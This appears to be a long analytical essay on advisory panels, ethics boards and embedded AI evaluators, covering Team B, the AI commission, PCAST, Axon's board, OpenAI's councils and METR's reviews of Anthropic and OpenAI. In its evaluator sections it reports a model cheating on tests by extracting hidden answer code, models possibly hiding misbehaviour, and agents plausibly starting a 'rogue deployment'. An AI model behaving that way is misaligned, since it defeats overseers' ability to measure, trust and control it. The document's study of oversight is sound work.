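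The Senate committee had declined to decide which side was right about the Soviet Union, but Wallop also thought nobody could judge an estimate's quality without judging its accuracy. His point is hard to answer, and by that standard Team B does badly. In 1989 a CIA review found that the estimates written from 1974 to 1986 had repeatedly exaggerated how fast the Soviets would modernise their intercontinental forces. The critics were right that analysts had underestimated the build-up of the 1960s, but by 1976 analysts were already overestimating Soviet progress. Team B was not responsible for the estimates of 1974 and 1975, but its advice would have made them worse.

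The Senate committee found that the two technical teams had a real exchange with the agencies' analysts and made useful contributions. The team on Soviet objectives had much less give and take with the analysts, and the committee concluded that the choice of its members had "predetermined" the outcome. The comparison is rough, because the difference in subject probably mattered as well as the difference in membership. Measurements can settle an argument about a missile's accuracy more easily than one about what Soviet leaders wanted.

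Team B is therefore a documented case of capture in one sense, because its sponsors picked members for the answer they were likely to give. Nobody had to bribe or pressure the members, who appear to have believed what they wrote. Choosing committed critics can still be useful if someone neutral judges the argument, but here the board that heard both sides had wanted a bleaker estimate and had helped choose the critics.

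### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the AI commission in the defence act of August 2018. Leaders of congressional committees chose 12 of its 15 members, the defence secretary chose two and the commerce secretary one. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission. Safra Catz ran Oracle, Andy Jassy ran Amazon's cloud-computing business, Eric Horvitz was a senior scientist at Microsoft, and Andrew Moore led AI work at Google's cloud business. The others included former officials, investors and heads of research institutes. Because so many people made the appointments, choosing members who would all favour the same answer would have been harder than it was with Team B.

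In its final report in March 2021, the commission warned that the United States was not ready to compete with China or defend itself in an age of AI. It urged Congress to double civilian spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. The commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons but wanted people to keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. It also recommended safeguards for privacy and civil rights when the government used AI.

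Some of the commission's recommendations became law before it published its final report. The defence act for 2021 put the Pentagon's AI centre under the deputy defence secretary and allowed for a high-level steering committee on new technology. It also set up a task force to plan a national AI research resource, which would give academics access to computing power and data. The commission had drafted legislative text for Congress to use, so the link between its advice and these provisions is fairly clear.

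The commission's influence on the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 is less clear. The act provided about $52 billion for the American semiconductor industry. The commission had called for such support, but so had chip makers and many members of Congress. Lawmakers did not adopt the commission's proposals for a new academy to train government technologists or for a technology council under the vice president.

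Executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle served on the commission, and all four companies stood to gain from advice that the government should use more AI. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose them to share cloud-computing contracts worth up to $9 billion. The commission may not have helped them win the work, since they were the largest American suppliers and the Pentagon had been trying to buy such services since before the commission first met.

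CNBC reported in 2022 that Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired the commission, and that he had not disclosed them publicly. It found no sign that he had broken any rules, and his spokesperson said he had followed them.

The commission did much of its early work in private. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued for its records and for access to its meetings. That December Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that the commission was a government agency under the Freedom of Information Act. The government then argued that an agency could not also be an advisory committee under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. In June 2020 McFadden ruled that it could be both, so the commission had to open its meetings and records to the public.

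By then the commission had sent Congress an interim report and a first set of recommendations. The lawsuit opened the second half of its work to the public but did not change its membership or reveal what the members owned.

The best defence of the membership is that much of the expertise was in industry. A few companies had most of the computing power and many of the leading researchers, and Horvitz and Moore were respected computer scientists. An academic panel could also get things badly wrong. JASON, whose members choose one another, had advised the Pentagon in 2017 to spend only modestly on general-purpose AI. But these are better reasons to consult companies than to give their executives votes. The commission could have learned how data centres work from Amazon's engineers without having Jassy vote on how much computing the government should pay for.

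### Conflict of interest and proven capture

A panel member has a conflict of interest if they stand to gain from particular advice. Proving capture also requires showing that the interest changed the advice, or that the sponsor picked members for their views, as happened with Team B. Good evidence would include drafts that grew milder after a member objected, or votes that split according to members' commercial interests.

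Changing a panel's members does not prove capture either. Early in George W. Bush's presidency, all the members of the State Department's arms-control advisory board lost their positions, according to its chairman, Richard Garwin. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Arms Control Panel Dismissed* (2001) adds that the department re-formed the board in 2005 with new members. Officials could have chosen friendlier advisers, but showing that they did would require comparing the two boards' advice.

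No comparable evidence has emerged against the AI commission. The research resource it proposed shows why capture is hard to establish. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of big technology companies, objected that renting the computing from commercial clouds would strengthen the companies that already dominated AI. But university researchers had also campaigned for the resource, because they could not afford enough computing themselves. Since people with and without a commercial stake supported the proposal, a panel of professors might well have recommended it too.

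The commission said much more about how the government should buy and pay for AI than about whether the law should restrain the companies that developed it. That gap may be more revealing than its proposals. Its mandate was national security and competition, which could explain the emphasis without any self-interest, though executives who saw little need to regulate their own industry would have been comfortable with that mandate.

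### The president's science council in 2026

Catz now sits on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), where industry has a much larger share of the seats. President Trump re-established the council in January 2025 with up to 24 members from industry, universities and government, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025). He named the first members on March 25, 2026. A month earlier, members of Congress had written to the co-chairs about research funding and transparency on the council (Office of Rep. Foushee, 2026).

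Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, lists the first 13. At least eight have a direct stake in AI:

- Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, and Sergey Brin co-founded Google. Both companies build AI models.
- Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of AMD sell the chips that run such models.
- Michael Dell sells servers, and Catz and Larry Ellison come from Oracle, which rents out computing power.
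- Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm invests in AI companies.

Two more members run nuclear energy companies, which could sell electricity to data centres. The only university scientist is the physicist John Martinis, who also co-founded a quantum computing company. Garisto counted nine technology billionaires on the council (*Trump's new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires*, 2026). In Trump's first term, eight of the 15 people who served on it were university scientists and only two were chief executives.

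AERA's *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council* (2026) points out that the president's order called for members with "diverse perspectives". *Public advocates, private advisors* notes that FACA's balance rule gives the president considerable freedom to decide what counts as balance. The White House said it would appoint more members, so the proportions could change.

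The council also began with a goal. David Sacks, who co-chairs it with the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said it would make recommendations to ensure that America "leads—and wins" in AI. A panel can pursue that goal and still give honest advice about risk, but members who saw the goal as their main task might hesitate to recommend anything that delayed a new model.

On October 15, 2026, a White House task force on AI asked the council directly about risk, commissioning a report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability" (Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The task force has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force's leaders warned AI companies not to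 delay reporting incidents, but that their first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. The council does not appear to have published any advice on AI yet.

Its members' interests do not all favour lenient rules. Strict rules on controlling models could cost Meta and Google money, but they could also burden rivals without a seat on the council. *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Trump left out Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. Nobody from Anthropic was among the first 13 members either. Nvidia, by contrast, sells chips to many AI developers, so it would lose business from anything that slowed the whole industry.

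The conflict of interest is plain, but it is too early to allege capture because there is no advice to examine. Drafts and minutes might eventually show whether members weakened a finding that threatened their companies, but only if the council's subcommittees release them.

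## Ethics boards and expert councils appointed by technology companies

The president can fill his science council with technology executives, but the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) still limits how he runs it. A company that appoints its own panel sets all the rules. It chooses the members, decides what they see and can close the panel at any time.

On March 26, 2019, Google announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to advise it on subjects such as face recognition. One member was Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove her because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. On April 4, nine days after the announcement, Google ended the council before it had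 met, saying the council could not work as intended "in the current environment".

Google had chosen people with differing politics, roughly as FACA's balance rule requires of federal agencies. But no law obliged Google to keep the council once the choice became embarrassing, and its own staff pressed it to act.

### Axon's board and face recognition

In April 2018, Axon, which makes Taser stun weapons and police body cameras, set up an outside board on AI, and more than 40 civil rights, technology and other groups immediately objected (Segarra 2018, *Police Body Cameras Could Get Facial Recognition Technology*). A letter that month, posted on the website of the digital rights group EFF (2018), urged the board to rule out live face recognition on body cameras as "categorically unethical".

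The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) describes the board's working arrangements. Axon picked the first members, though most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates it invited declined. The board then suggested and approved others, and had 11 members by 2019. Axon offered each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two annual meetings. It also paid $20,000 to the Policing Project, a New York University centre that provided the board's staff. The centre's director, Barry Friedman, sat on the board and later chaired it.

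Axon's ethics board had good access to the company. Chief executive Rick Smith regularly came to meetings, engineers answered written questions, and members wrote that Axon had never refused them information. Members signed limited confidentiality agreements that let them discuss a technology once Axon had made it public, but not a product Axon dropped before release. This makes the board's influence hard to measure, because members believed they could do the most good by talking the company out of bad ideas early, and they could not describe those cases.

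In June 2019 the board advised against face recognition on body cameras. It found the technology too unreliable, and less accurate for women, young people and people of colour. It asked Axon to commit not to develop products that match a face to a database, but supported software that only detects faces, which helps police blur them before releasing footage. Axon agreed to the commitment, according to the Policing Project's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board*. Smith was more guarded in a statement quoted by Complex, citing technical limits as well as ethical concerns and saying Axon would not sell face matching on its body cameras "at this time".

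Smith also told an interviewer that without the board the company might have gone ahead before it understood what could go wrong, which is good evidence of the board's influence. But Axon had told the board that none of its staff were working on a face-matching product, so it gave up only a possible future product, and dozens of outside groups had asked for much the same thing. The board probably deserves credit for getting a public commitment from a company that could easily have stayed silent.

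The commitment did not last. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compared people's faces with a watch list. Smith called the test early field research rather than a product launch.

### The Taser drone

Axon also consulted the board about a drone that could fire a Taser. By the spring of 2022 the company was considering a small pilot, in which police would use the drone only where it might keep an officer from having to fire a gun. The board voted eight to four against the pilot. The members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls a responsible trial would need, and they had begun to write a public report.

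Then, in May, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On June 2 Axon announced a much bigger plan to station Taser drones in schools and other public places, with AI-powered surveillance cameras streaming live video. Friedman said Axon had never asked the board about using the drones in schools, according to WIRED's *Axon’s Taser-Drone Plans Prompt AI Ethics Board Resignations*.

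Nine members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned on June 6. (The Washington Examiner's *Company ethics board members resign over plan to arm drones with Tasers* reports that the board had 12 members, while Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) reports 13.) In the *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they acknowledged that they were "advisory only" and that Axon had rejected their advice before. This time they objected because Axon had broken its commitment to consult them and had embraced the constant live surveillance they had warned against for years. Before the announcement, they had also pleaded with the company to hold back.

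Axon paused the project. Smith called it unfortunate that members had left "before we heard or had a chance to address their technical questions" (Fronteras Desk, *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*). He had earlier argued that the drone could save lives and that the public needed to discuss the idea (MPR News, *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, 2022). Friedman replied that Axon would have nothing ready for a couple of years, so it had no need to bypass the board. His reply is convincing, since the board was already preparing a report that the public could have discussed.

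The company probably followed the board's advice in 2019 but not in 2022 because it had less to give up the first time. Face recognition did not yet work well enough. The drone was an idea that Smith believed in, and after Uvalde he wanted to be seen offering an answer to school shootings.

### OpenAI's well-being council

On October 14, 2025, OpenAI announced a council to advise it on how ChatGPT affects people's emotions and mental health. The council had eight members, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI*. Its members included David Bickham, who studies young people's use of social media at Boston Children's Hospital, and David Mohr, who runs a Northwestern University centre on technology for treating depression and anxiety. By June 2026, OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) listed six people and gave no reason for the change.

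The council's job is to advise, ask questions and help define healthy use of AI. It cannot make decisions, and OpenAI wrote in the announcement that "we remain responsible for the decisions we make". OpenAI had already consulted several of the experts informally about its parental controls. OpenAI says they helped it choose which controls to build first and influenced the tone of the messages it sends when a teenager may be in distress.

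On the day OpenAI announced the council, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT would soon offer erotica to adults. When OpenAI briefed the council on this "adult mode" in January 2026, the members unanimously opposed it, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They argued that users could become emotionally dependent and that minors would find ways to access it. One member warned that OpenAI might create a "sexy suicide coach".

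OpenAI kept going, and in March it was still planning a text-only version of adult mode, as Engadget reported in *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. Later that month the Financial Times revealed that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely. It still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

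The outcome matches the advice, but OpenAI had plenty of other reasons to stop. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) lists several:

- Models trained on sexual material also produced scenes of illegal acts, which engineers struggled to filter out.
- The system for estimating users' ages was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. If it erred equally often with minors, it would treat about 100,000 of every million as adults.
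- Some employees thought the feature had little to do with the company's mission.
- Some investors saw little profit in it and a lot of risk to OpenAI's reputation, at a time when the company faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths.

heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* reports that investors' criticism and internal resistance were decisive. The council may have strengthened both, since the age-estimation errors supported its warning about minors. But OpenAI carried on for about two months after a unanimous objection, so the council's advice was clearly not enough to stop the feature. The public learned of that advice from journalists, and without them OpenAI could have presented the decision either as its own idea or as proof that it listens to experts.

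### The mathematicians who turned down a company board

A group of mathematicians had more influence on a narrower question. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a new internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems, and said it was considering how to inform mathematicians (OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*). OpenAI had approached several mathematicians about forming an external advisory board, but with its agreement they set up an independent group instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). The nine members take no pay, publish their recommendations and will advise any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics significantly.

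The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, not OpenAI, provides technical support to AGMAI's members. One member, Martin Hairer, wrote that they had accepted no limits on their public statements apart from "the obvious confidentiality requirements". He expected AI companies to use the group's statements for publicity and knew the companies could ignore them, but thought that refusing to talk would leave mathematicians with little right to complain (Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*).

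AGMAI published its advice on September 29, 2026, after receiving more than 600 replies from mathematicians. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* begins by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. For results that companies release anyway, it recommends an archive that no AI company controls. It also asks companies to disclose their prompts, costs and failed attempts, and to help pay for the work of understanding the proofs.

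On October 6 OpenAI published 722 papers and wrote in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had drawn on this advice. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI included computer-checkable proofs and disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems. The group had asked for that kind of figure. But OpenAI still hadn't released the model, and it put the papers in its own repository on GitHub, a code-sharing site, while it looked for an alternative run by mathematicians.

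The mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*). The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) accused OpenAI of taking its legitimacy from the advisers while ignoring their main request, and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company.

The association is right that OpenAI gained a respectable endorsement for its process. But the model had solved many of the problems before the group existed, so the advice could only have changed how OpenAI published those results. It seems to have had some effect on that. The group published its recommendations a week before the release, so anyone can check which ones OpenAI followed, which isn't possible for the well-being council.

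### Resignation as a sanction

Axon's drone project is the best evidence that resignation can work. Within days of announcing the plan, the company had lost most of its ethics board, attracted a lot of bad publicity and paused the project. But Axon also faced protests on social media. EFF (2022), whose surveillance litigation director was one of the nine who resigned, thanked the protesters as well as the board, and described the plan as thwarted only "for now". Axon later bought a company that makes military drones, according to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*.

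Axon also had little to lose by giving way, because the drone was still years from use. A company about to release a model that it had spent billions of dollars training would lose much more from a delay, and might prefer to accept a week of bad publicity.

The other cases are less encouraging. Neither Acquisti's withdrawal nor the employees' petition changed what Google built, though the petition ended the council. Three members of the drug panel that had voted against aducanumab resigned in 2021, but the approval stood. Two names disappeared from OpenAI's list without public explanation, so outsiders cannot tell whether those members resigned, and the change put no visible pressure on the company.

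Advisers also lose access and influence when they resign, and they can do it only once. The nine who left Axon gave up what they called an "unparalleled view" of what police suppliers were planning, along with the chance to object before the next announcement. The scientists who opposed missile defence could appeal to senators who controlled its budget, whereas former company advisers depend on customers, employees or investors caring enough to act.

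### The case for a board without authority

Companies can reasonably argue that the people accountable for a product should decide whether to sell it. Giving outsiders a veto might also make a company warier of showing them unfinished work, or tempt it to appoint people who would never use the veto. Axon's board made a practical case for advice in 2019, writing that a company can change a design cheaply at an early stage and that its own deliberations appeared to have altered which products Axon developed. The board could not examine every product, so it gave Axon's staff questions about benefits, harms and possible misuse to work through themselves.

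Some evidence supports this argument. Even as they resigned, the nine members credited the board with getting Axon to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media and to support legislation on licence-plate readers. OpenAI's advisers affected the wording of its messages to parents. None of these boards could test a product as thoroughly as the evaluators now working inside AI companies can, but much of the boards' advice did not require such testing.

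Most of these improvements came on matters where management had not yet committed itself. Advice had much less effect on the drone and adult mode, which the chief executives had personally championed, until other people objected too. A company could give its board more influence, without giving it a veto, by agreeing to wait for the board's written advice before announcing a product and letting the board publish that advice. Axon had promised to involve its board at the earliest possible stage, but the members had no way to enforce that promise when the company broke it.

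## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Axon's ethics board met twice a year and learned about new products mainly from the people building them. An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company for weeks or months, with nearly the same access as employees, and can go through the company's data instead of waiting for a briefing. The most prominent is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR studies AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer on their own, to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them.

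Evaluators usually take on narrower questions than panels do. Axon asked its board whether to try out an armed drone, and the answer depended on values as well as facts. METR measures what a model can do, or judges whether the evidence supports what a company has written about its risks. Others then decide how to respond to METR's findings.

Evaluators may also have more to lose by being blunt. Most panel members have other careers, but evaluators do this work full time. AI companies control the access evaluators need and are obvious places for them to look for their next job. One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 had discussed a role there and declined an offer, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague with no such conflict to review that person's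 work.

### From testing models to reviewing risk reports

METR started inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and split off in 2023. Its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude was informal. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* said this work should not be considered an audit. METR had signed non-disclosure agreements, had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and had no formal assurance that its findings would affect a release.

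METR still tests models shortly before release, but its June 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows the limits of such tests. METR tried to estimate the length of the software tasks that the model could complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden code that revealed the expected answer. Counting the cheating as failure gave an estimate of about 11 hours, and counting it as success gave more than 270. METR considered neither figure robust. It relied partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. It also warned that later models might seem better behaved only because they had learned to hide their misbehaviour. Checking for that would require deep access to a company's internal systems.

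Anthropic had already begun to offer more access by asking METR to review its risk reports, in which the company argues that the danger from its models is low. For the first review, in October 2025, Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. The following March, METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what Anthropic supplied for that review: five passages missing from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

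In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, a wider study. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and told it how their staff used those models, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

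### A review that changed a report

METR's clearest effect on a company's work came from its May 8, 2026 review of part of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR replied, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

Much of the argument relied on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. One respondent had left a question blank, and Anthropic had counted it as a no. METR also thought the company had overlooked an intermediate danger, that AI might greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of that research itself.

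Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed if the report had been its only evidence. But by May it had results from its own tests of Opus 4.6, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key area of research.

Anthropic planned to revise the report, and METR published two versions of its review. One covered the report as METR first received it, and the other accounted for the expected changes. METR expected the public report to include the substance of those changes, if not the exact wording, and promised another review if Anthropic made other changes that affected METR's opinion.

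This case does well on the four-step test of influence. The February report records Anthropic's position, the review records the advice, and METR wrote its second version around the planned revisions. But the advice affected the written case for a decision that Anthropic had already made. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 before the review came out, and METR's agreement about the risk gave Anthropic no reason to withdraw the model.

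The August risk report covered the danger METR had said was missing. Anthropic estimated how much AI was already speeding up its research, and the private version of the report included leading indicators, a kind of evidence METR had recommended. Anthropic had its own reasons to track the speed-up, so METR may deserve only part of the credit.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators lasting access like that of employees. On October 15 the company announced that it had started with a team from METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would therefore examine the material and publish their reasoning.

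Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace, and access to internal tools similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access and narrower rights to publish.

Donors, not Anthropic, fund METR, which refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It does accept large numbers of free tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for the use of their models.

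Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but before publication it can redact passages containing sensitive information in categories the two sides agreed on in advance. Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of these categories, so the limit is weaker than it sounds. In return, METR may disclose that Anthropic has redacted something and whether a finding depended heavily on the redacted material. Nixon's science advisers had no such right to disclose when officials asked them to keep quiet about missile defence.

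OpenAI had much more control over METR's June report. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text. The staff were informally understood to be checking only for confidential information, and METR wrote that it had not changed its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

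In November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). The table compares the terms of these agreements with earlier terms.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators could see | The company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Early tests of GPT-4 and Claude | The models, under non-disclosure agreements | METR had no right to publish its findings |
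| Four-company report, May 2026 | Internal models and some non-public information | Companies chose which non-public evidence METR could disclose |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The model before release, and information OpenAI chose to share | OpenAI had to approve the text |
| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Much of what Anthropic's own risk teams see | Anthropic can redact within agreed categories |
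| Four assessors at OpenAI, November 2026 | Whatever falls within each assessor's agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

OpenAI's November terms are better than its June terms because the assessors publish independently. However, an agreed scope can still stop them from following evidence into another part of the company. Assessors can refuse a request to delay publication, but one that hopes to be invited back has a reason to agree. Delay can also make a finding useless, as it did with the Garwin report on the supersonic airliner. Having four assessors gives OpenAI's critics some protection, since the company would find it harder to explain losing all four than losing one.

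### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to resident bank examiners, the government officials who work inside the largest American banks. Both can examine internal records over a long period and notice problems that management has not reported.

But a bank cannot refuse to let examiners in, because the law entitles them to inspect its affairs. The agencies they work for can also fine a bank, remove its executives or order it to change its practices. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, and it can sanction the company only by publishing what it finds.

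Evaluators can publish more of their findings than bank examiners, whose findings about individual banks are mostly confidential. In this way METR is more like the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, though no law guarantees METR a role or requires anyone to publish its findings.

Legal powers would not be enough by themselves. Federal Reserve supervisors found many of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses before it collapsed in 2023 but did not make the bank fix them in time. A regulator that is slow to use its powers may do less good than an evaluator who promptly publishes a warning. Unlike a supervised bank, however, an AI company that dislikes the warning can end a voluntary arrangement.

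Anthropic has partly acknowledged the problem. It plans to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Congress could also use its subpoena power now. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

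### The assessment of November 5, 2026

METR's most ambitious work at Anthropic examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. It ran from August 12, two months before Anthropic announced the new arrangement, to October 29. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for just over eleven weeks, or roughly half a person-year.

The evaluators interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied staff surveys, headcount, computing power used in training, and test scores for released and unreleased models. Anthropic also showed them forecasts for a future model. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between making models more capable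 and making them safer, before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applied to well-specified tasks, which have clear goals and easily checked results. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times the earlier rate or as high as three times.

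The main public evidence is an Anthropic index that combines many test results into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this gap may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals' are.

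METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled from one unit to two, it would have been about 1.2 units without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year.

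The assessment also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public August risk report, the company acknowledged that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The confidential text that METR read was less definite. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate in that text was just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But the company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

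On that indicator, the public wording was accurate by a margin of 1.5 per cent. Anthropic could defend the wording on the grounds that it expected its estimate to be on the high side. But the uncertainty was far larger than the margin, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Someone who read only the public report would have had little reason to think Anthropic considered a doubling plausible.

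The wording mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for the risk that AI would automate its research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 had been low, but said they might plausibly have crossed the threshold by then. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who had not presented herself as one of the investigators, read her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy and wrote on her own blog that she thought the company had already passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

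### What readers can check

METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had exercised its right to redact most of the evidence METR found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

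Readers can examine METR's analysis of Anthropic's index, see how much the result changes with the method, and decide whether 1.4 or 1.9 is the better figure. They can also look at the scores of released models, but these give a less complete picture. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump in ability rather than a steady acceleration, and that the unreleased models make steady acceleration much more convincing.

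METR also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. The hidden material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. A reader knows that METR looked for bottlenecks and found no obvious ones, but cannot judge how hard it looked or whether another researcher would agree. Readers also cannot tell whether any redaction protected Anthropic from embarrassment rather than competition. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain about them.

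Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said at a conference in October that evaluators' inconsistent methods made their results hard to compare, and that repeating a test might require the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. In practice, only another evaluator whom Anthropic had admitted could repeat most of METR's work.

News coverage can make the finding seem firmer than it is. AP (2026) reported that, according to an independent monitoring group, Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. This is a fair one-sentence summary, but it omits the range, the limitation to well-specified tasks and the redactions.

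Readers of Team B's conclusions in 1976 were worse off, because the whole report stayed secret. METR described its uncertainty and marked where evidence was missing. Mowshowitz says METR's team had not anticipated a substantial acceleration, so its experts don't seem to have simply found what they expected.

### METR's ties, size and revocable access

The most forceful criticism of the arrangement came on September 16, before METR had published its assessment. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that it was not, because METR was too close to Anthropic and too small to watch it, and because Anthropic could take away any authority METR had.

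Gyges first cited METR's own disclosures as evidence of the ties. METR had written that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shared a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges thought an accounting firm with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

Gyges also questioned METR's finances. Free tokens may be worth millions of dollars, so he did not think METR could call itself independent merely because it refused cash. He traced another $10 million to a programme at the research organisation RAND whose money came from Coefficient Giving. That foundation's main funders have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works there. Gyges suspected that the foundation had always meant the money to reach METR, but admitted he could not prove it.

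METR's published conflict-of-interest policy addresses some of these concerns. METR promises to disclose any conflict it cannot remove, as it did with the job offer. Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, and it has a small contract with the European Union's AI office. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months, according to METR's *Updates*. That is enough that METR would not have to close if one donor with a stake in Anthropic withdrew. But disclosing a friendship does not make a reviewer impartial, and the companies under review still supply the tokens.

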